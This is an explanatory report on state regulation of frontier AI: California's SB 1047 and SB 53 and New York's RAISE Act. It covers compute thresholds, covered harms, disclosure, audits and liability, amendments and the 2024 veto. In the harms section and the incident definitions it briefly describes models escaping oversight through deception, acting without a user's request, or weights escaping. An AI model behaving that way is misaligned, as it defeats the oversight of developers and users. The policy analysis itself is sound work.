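# California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: state regulation of frontier AI

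## What the bills regulate and how a state bill becomes law

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are state bills to regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewritten version closely resembles SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

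States took up AI regulation because Congress had passed no comprehensive statute on AI. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists the European Union, California and New York as regulating the development of frontier models, and the US federal government as not doing so. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that California should put guardrails on AI if Congress would not, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Hochul gave a similar reason when she signed the RAISE Act, saying that the federal government "lags behind" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). California is also where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters, and a safety plan that a developer publishes to satisfy California is available to everyone. The Trump administration has objected to this arrangement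 and sought preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

### Frontier models and training compute

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most advanced general-purpose models available at the time. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Such a list becomes outdated within months, and a company needs to know before it starts building a model whether a law will apply. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act therefore define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

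That figure is an amount of training compute. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process the training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Sexton compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. ABC News, in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, and the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, wrongly describe the threshold as a speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly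 10,000 of the chips a year.

Legislators care about this number because of scaling laws. As developers use more compute for training, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting compute to avoid regulation also generally produces a weaker model. They estimate that the computing bill for a 10^26 run is about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25, which leaves most startups and university laboratories well below the threshold. That protection weakens over time because, by their figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years.

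The 10^26 figure comes from President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order, issued on October 30, required companies to report to the government on the training and security of very large models. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models counted, and until the Secretary did so, it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025), but California's legislators had already used the figure in SB 1047, adding a second condition that the training cost more than $100 million.

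Wiener defended the threshold on the grounds that it left out models already on the market, which developers had tested for dangerous abilities. ABC News reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model met it. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, wrote that by June 2025 at least 30 models had passed 10^25, the European Union's threshold, while only a handful had probably passed 10^26. The same source projected 239 models above 10^26 by 2030. If the threshold stays where it is, a test meant to identify the next generation of models will cover a good deal of routine work.

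The opposite failure, missing a dangerous model because it used too little compute, has drawn more criticism. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told ABC News that developers were already doing more with smaller models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways in which capability now arises after training ends:

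- A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.
- A modest model can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory.
- Engineers can compress abilities that used to need a data center into a model that runs on a home computer.

In a hypothetical example, Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts when it runs. California counts only the operations used in training, so its count would leave out the computation used for those attempts.

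SB 53 addresses one loophole by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training that developers apply to a base model, in its compute total. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by stopping just short of 10^26 and calling the rest of the training something else. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting these rounds because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total in 2024, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. But they also acknowledged that such improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is a fair reason for a legislature to count them.

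Regulators could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities. The European Union can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, and a 2026 federal order, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, would use classified benchmark tests to identify the models it covers. Such tests come closer to what people are worried about, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. For that reason, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an "initial filter", with closer examination to decide what a developer must do. Ansari thinks the compute approach is incomplete but also accepts it as a first screen.

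There is less disagreement about the 10^26 threshold than the rhetoric suggests, and what remains depends on how strict the requirements attached to it are. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements. By that standard, the threshold is easier to defend in SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information, than in SB 1047, which attached shutdown requirements and new legal liability to it.

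### The harms the bills address

Three kinds of harm recur in the bills, and all three already appear in Biden's order. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The fear is that a model could give an untrained person a specialist's knowledge. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) refers to "expert-level assistance" and excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

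SB 53 treats cyberattacks more narrowly than Biden's order did. The order covered models that find and exploit software flaws automatically, whoever directs them. SB 53 covers an attack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", along with conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An attack in which a criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does.

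The third and least familiar kind is loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The order described it as escaping human oversight through "deception or obfuscation".

The bills count such events only when they are very large. CSIS found that the state bills current in June 2026 set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, though details vary by bill. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state bills leave discrimination, deepfakes and fraud, which now affect far more people, to other laws.

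### Four regulatory tools

A legislature can try to prevent these harms by requiring disclosure or audits, or by imposing a duty of care or liability. Much of the argument over the three bills was about which of these to use.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information or send it to the state. The developer may have to post a plan for managing severe risks, issue a report with each new model, or notify officials when something goes wrong. Protecting employees who raise concerns also helps bring information to light. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that leading developers already published much of this information voluntarily, though not consistently, so the added cost is small. The weakness of disclosure is that a company can be fully open about its plan even if the plan is poor.

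A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions, whatever its published plan says, and a court or regulator can later decide that it did not. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 imposed this kind of duty by barring a company from deploying a large model in New York if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Such a rule is difficult to apply because there is little settled practice to show what is reasonable for a technology this new. SB 53 says that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but this wording appears in the legislative findings at the front of the act, which are not binding.

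In an audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety commitments. A 2025 Michigan bill would have required one every year. Audits differ from third-party evaluations, in which outside experts test what a model can do, but the debate often confuses the two. CSIS found no agreement among the states on whether to require outside checks. Illinois lawmakers approved a bill, SB 315, that requires them, while SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

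Liability makes a developer legally responsible for harm that its model causes. SB 1047 would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled what the bill called critical harms. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful without officials having to specify how. But the company pays only after the harm has occurred, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay. By contrast, the state can seek civil penalties under SB 53 from a developer that breaks one of the law's rules, for instance by failing to publish a required document, even if no one has been harmed.

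### How a bill becomes law in California

"SB" stands for Senate Bill, a bill introduced by a state senator. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* sets out the stages. A bill goes first to one or more policy committees, and then to an appropriations committee if it would cost the state money. Each committee can reject the bill, hold it, or pass it with amendments. An ordinary bill then needs 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Because the text can change at every stage, a claim about what SB 1047 required is clear only if it identifies the version.

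The final text passed by both houses, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. A chart from the California State Senate gives 12 days for the decision, but the period is longer at the end of a session. In 2024 the legislature had until August 31 to pass bills and the governor had until September 30 to act on them, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *California Legislature Overview*. A two-thirds vote in both houses can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls overrides "extremely rare". The governor cannot rewrite parts of a policy bill and send it back, so Newsom had to either accept SB 1047 as passed or veto it.

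### How a bill becomes law in New York

New York's formal process is similar. The section of its constitution that the New York State Senate publishes as *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* requires the legislature to present each bill to the governor, who signs it or returns it with objections. In practice, the legislature passes most of its bills by early June (839 of them in 2023) and then holds them until the governor asks for them. According to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed*, governors usually request simple bills first and the most contentious ones in December, sometimes as late as New Year's Eve. The governor has 10 days to act after a bill is delivered, or 30 days if it is delivered after December 21, not counting Sundays.

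Those months leave time for bargaining, which usually produces a chapter amendment. The governor agrees to sign the bill, and legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill early in the next session that amends the first. The governor outlines the changes in a memo at signing. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the deal is informal, that the talks are closed to the public, and that the original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill.

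The RAISE Act followed this course. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025, but Governor Hochul received it only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She then reached a compromise with its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). "The RAISE Act" can therefore mean either the bill passed in June 2025 or the quite different amended version.

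New Yorkers disagree about whether this is a good way to make law. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended about one bill in seven, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. In one case, her office had the public database removed from a bill meant to reveal who owned companies. Critics told them that such deals gut bills out of public view. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who sponsored that bill, still thought an amendment "preferable to a veto", since legislators can try to pass the rest later. The practice gave Hochul an option that Newsom lacked in 2024.

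### Five questions for judging the laws

A law can have more or less effect than its text suggests. Five questions help to tell which has happened here.

1. Whom does the law cover? A compute threshold picks out models, and a revenue threshold picks out companies rich enough to carry the heavier duties. Either can miss a developer whose models are dangerous.
2. What does it make developers do that they were not doing already? Several had published safety plans before any state required one.
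3. What information does it produce, and who gets to see it? A report that goes to a state office in confidence may help officials and still tell the public nothing.
4. Does anyone enforce it? That takes an agency with the staff to notice a violation as well as the legal power to punish one.
5. Can it be corrected when it proves wrong or out of date? SB 53 has California's Department of Technology review its main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

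## SB 1047 in 2024: what the bill required and what was cut before the final vote

SB 1047 combined disclosure, a duty of care, audits and liability. Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the dates of its dozen versions. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed most duties on developers of very large models and lighter duties on cloud providers and auditors.

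### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and required computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated this cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That company then counted as the developer and took on the duties. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to account for it in its own precautions. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

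The examples below take Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations as the market price.

| Example | Operations | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model A | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | Covered model |
| New model B | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | Not covered, because it costs too little |
| Model A, fine-tuned by a second company | 4 × 10^25 | $28 million | New covered model, with the second company as developer |
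| Model A, fine-tuned by a third company | 2 × 10^25 | $14 million | Derivative of model A |

At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the compute threshold, so the cost condition decides which new models count. As computing got cheaper, a model would have needed more compute to be covered. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which houses the Department of Technology, could have changed the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) presented the fixed $100 million as reassurance for startups, but also warned that the legislature might have to act if dangerous models became cheaper to train. It reported that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the compute threshold.

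The committee had more serious doubts about fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. But the bill made the original developer responsible even for copies that other people fine-tuned with almost a third of the compute that made a model covered, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible."

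Amendments in August added the $10 million figure to protect people who fine-tune open models on modest budgets, but also put it in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the bill then treated a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative, although the committee had worried specifically about cheap fine-tuning. This looks like a drafting error. The original developer might still have been responsible if the underlying model had materially enabled the harm.

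### Critical harm

Most of the duties referred to "critical harm", which meant one of four kinds of event that a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
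- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties"; SB 53 later set it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked to narrow the covered harms by removing the last category, which it considered too vague. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had reported in April that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted to broaden them by dropping the $500 million minimum, because testers could hardly work out in advance whether an attack would exceed it. The legislature kept both provisions.

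Amendments narrowed the exception for harms that people could cause without AI. The February text counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. The June amendments limited the exception to harms from publicly accessible information, and the August amendments limited it further, to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explained the August change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by saying that a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a method for releasing a bioweapon should not be excused just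 because each paper was public.

### Duties before training

The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft and tampering before they began training it. The precautions had to suit the risks, including attackers with great skill and resources.

It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the document that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act call a frontier AI framework. The protocol had to set out:

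- protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of care if staff carried them out
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- how the tests dealt with later modifications, and with the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one
- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down
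- the procedure for changing the protocol

The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following them. Senior staff had to ensure that it followed them, and the company had to review the protocol every year. It also had to publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

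Much of this was already industry practice. Anthropic listed its own policy alongside those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic, and noted that 16 companies had promised in May 2024 to publish such plans. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic added that some companies still had no such plan, and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. SB 1047 would have set minimum contents for the plans and legally required companies to follow them.

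The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. Before doing so, it had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement was among the provisions that most alarmed people who work on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The February definition covered all copies on any computer in a person's "custody, control, or possession", and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into models they gave away. The privacy committee's June amendments limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled.

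That settled the shutdown problem for open models, but a larger one remained. The last duty before training was to take reasonable care, through any other appropriate measures, to prevent covered models and derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. This duty had no exception for copies outside the developer's control. A company that released a model for download would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but it would have had to consider carefully what those people might do with them.

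### Duties at release and afterward

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

The developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The privacy committee had tightened this rule in June. Earlier versions told developers to "refrain" from release, and the committee, citing a dictionary, worried that this only required them to try. The rule also covered internal use, so a company could train and evaluate a risky model but could not use it for anything else.

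The final bill required each developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The February text had called for outside audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute objected that large technology companies should not grade "their own homework", and the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that outside audits might be crucial. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee made audits mandatory starting in 2028. Under that version, a developer would also have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill moved the start date up two years but dropped the certificate. An auditor could report failures and recommend improvements, but the developer could still release the model, subject to the bill's other rules.

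The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and later ones were due annually. Each statement had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

Safety incidents had to reach the Attorney General within 72 hours of the developer learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The California Legislature defined a safety incident as "an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in one of four ways:

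- A model acts on its own, without a user's request.
- Someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (its parameters), or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

A near miss could qualify as a reportable incident, since no harm had to occur. But the developer had to be able to see a demonstrable increase in the risk of a catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 would have met that test. The February version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no such condition and made any theft of a covered model's weights reportable.

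### Cloud providers, employees and CalCompute

The rules for cloud providers applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computers, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing. Wiener wanted these checks to make it harder for criminals and hostile states to train dangerous models on rented machines. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop them, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements.

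Employees could tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe their company was breaking the rules. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm when no rule was broken, even from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The company could not prevent such reports or retaliate. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel, give each person who used it a monthly update, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. Anthropic thought the protections were too broad and feared they would encourage leaks of intellectual property for reasons barely related to catastrophe.

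The bill also included a largely separate plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium would design it, and the provision would take effect only if the legislature funded it. To show the disparity CalCompute was meant to address, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a *Washington Post* report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's main language-processing group had 68. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised this part.

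### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General could sue a company for violating the bill, though employees could ask a court to stop retaliation. The bill gave victims of an AI disaster no new right to sue, but they kept any claim they had under existing law.

For most violations, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties from a developer only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could fall short of critical harm. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $14 million and $42 million for model A in the table. These penalties applied to violations from January 1, 2026. Whistleblower violations that also broke the state's Labor Code carried a separate penalty, which did not depend on harm. The Attorney General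 could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it.

Cloud providers and auditors would have faced smaller penalties, up to $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million for related violations, but these penalties did not require harm. A cloud provider could therefore have been fined for poor record-keeping, while a developer that never published a safety protocol would have faced only a court order until something went wrong.

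A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. The comparison would have given each company a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it would have helped less if all their protocols were weak. The bill would also have voided contracts that tried to pass a developer's liability on to its customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures set up to avoid paying.

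### The safety determination that disappeared

Unlike the final version, the February text required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could do so avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt a protocol, shutdown capability and other safeguards, and keep them until later tests showed that the model was safe.

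The Chamber of Commerce and allied industry groups called this a catch-22, arguing that a company could not test a model that did not exist and could not train the model until it had tested it. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that they had misread the bill. A developer had to consider whether it could make the determination. If it could not, which the committee thought likely in most cases, it could still go ahead with safeguards. The committee was right about the text, but the bill was easy to misread. By April 16 the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

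The Chamber repeated its objection, and in June the privacy committee removed the exemption. Wiener accepted the change at the June 18 hearing, according to CalMatters's transcript. The committee agreed that it made little sense to judge a model before it was trained, but it also saw no reason to exempt some very large models from rules written for such models. The objection therefore helped make the bill stricter in one respect, because every developer of a covered model now needed a protocol.

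### The Frontier Model Division and perjury

The February text would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, accredited outside reviewers, published anonymized incident reports, charged fees and advised the governor on AI emergencies. Its most important power was to issue safety guidance, because developers that could not make a safety determination would have had to implement all applicable guidance.

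Anthropic asked the legislature in July to cut the division from the bill. It argued that the agency would be setting standards in a field that had none, with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. The company said its own executives had spent months drafting its safety policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a weaker regulator, but its point about immature standards was sound. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already called the bill's language on guidance "arguably overly vague".

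The August amendments eliminated the division. Calvin attributed this to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over three of its jobs: updating the compute thresholds, making rules for auditors, and issuing safety guidance, which developers now only had to consider. The Board of Frontier Models, which the privacy committee had created in June to supervise the division, grew from five members to nine, and the agency's rules and guidance needed its approval.

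Some of the division's influence would have survived through the rules for auditors. Anthropic noted in August that these rules were binding and that auditors had to check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. The agency could therefore have shaped what counted as reasonable care through its rules for auditors. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement but found the wording ambiguous.

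The penalty of perjury was removed at the same time. The February version required a developer that declared its model safe to certify its reasons to the division under penalty of perjury, even if it had not yet trained the model. Anthropic asked for all such language to be removed. The final bill replaced certifications with the unsworn statement of compliance to the Attorney General. Calvin wrote that this created no new criminal liability, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied.

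### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The February text required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the model would not have a hazardous capability or that the safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm. The final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A developer that took sensible precautions and still suffered a disaster might have failed the earlier standard but could have met the later one.

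This change cannot be attributed to any one group. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that developers could not give assurances about a model before training it. Anthropic had criticized the "reasonable assurance" standard and proposed that courts weigh the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. Calvin said the amendment was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

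The new standard also brought the bill closer to existing law. California already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It was still unclear whether a developer would be responsible when someone else misused its model. Anthropic, which would have been bound by the rule, argued that developers should be responsible, within limits. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, no court blames the manufacturer, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, Anthropic argued, so it has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

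### Penalties before harm

Wiener's original bill allowed penalties of 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, whether or not anyone had been hurt. It allowed injunctions and orders to delete a model only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The August amendments applied that condition to all fines on developers except the whistleblower penalty. They also removed the condition from injunctions and dropped the explicit mention of deletion.

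Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, but its July letter proposed that the state should still be able to act when a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, or made false statements about one. The legislature restricted fines more than Anthropic had requested, which left the state with less power to punish a dishonest company before an accident. Anthropic complained in August that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Calvin thought this risk was small because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

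### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic had promised to support the bill if the legislature adopted all of the company's proposed changes. The table compares the main ones with the final text.

| Request in the July letter | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
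| Have companies publish a redacted protocol | Adopted |
| Remove the requirement for uniform public prices | Adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million, plus a compute minimum |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected: 72 hours |
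| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Rejected, though contractors' own duties became lighter |

The pricing rule would have required developers and cloud providers to sell access at published, uniform prices. Another of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, wanted the rule to protect startups from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Calvin, startups were among those who asked Wiener to remove it.

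In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own proposal and the earlier version. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic was more critical, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. That criticism fits the February text better than the August one, which left most of a protocol's content to the company, though it did mandate audits and a shutdown capability.

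The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents. In an August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. Assembly committee votes had also become more divided as the bill advanced. LegiPlex (2024), a legislative tracking service, recorded votes of 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in July and 11 to 3 in August. The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it later that month.

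## The veto of September 2024 and the arguments on both sides

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, the day before his deadline. The Senate's majority was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six votes short.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

AI developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener on August 21, the same day that Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, iSideWith reported. Imbue, a smaller company that thought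 it might one day train a covered model, also supported the bill.

Venture capitalists campaigned hard against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long legal critique, and NVCA (2024), the industry's national association, warned that the bill could stifle innovation. Some of this campaign was misleading. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know to be false. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives who had to swear to uncertain predictions would list every conceivable risk, making the documents less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury language.

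Researchers were also divided. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, supported the bill along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Opponents included Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI education group Fast.AI. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes him as saying that the bill placed "undue burdens" on development. Outside the field, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, women's groups and youth activists supported the bill.

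Members of Congress also opposed the bill, though federal lawmakers rarely take sides on state legislation. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto it if it reached him: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Longterm Wiki. Opposition from members of Newsom's own party probably made a veto easier for him.

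### Whether the harms were hypothetical

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already written to Wiener on August 7. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. She added that there were no standardized tests yet for whether a model could cause a critical harm. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

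Supporters replied that the legislature was dealing with present harms in other bills, and Newsom did sign more than a dozen AI bills that September. The main reply on testing came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi noted that leading developers had already promised the White House to test their models for such dangers. Lofgren had also claimed that the bill made companies follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. Gandhi answered that the bill did not require this and that NIST, the federal standards agency, had published guidance in July, though only in draft.

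Bengio and colleagues argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind a duty to reduce them. This does not follow, because companies would have paid for protocols and annual audits even if the danger was not real. A better argument for the bill is that someone has to test the models to find out how dangerous they are, and the bill would have required developers to run these tests and keep records.

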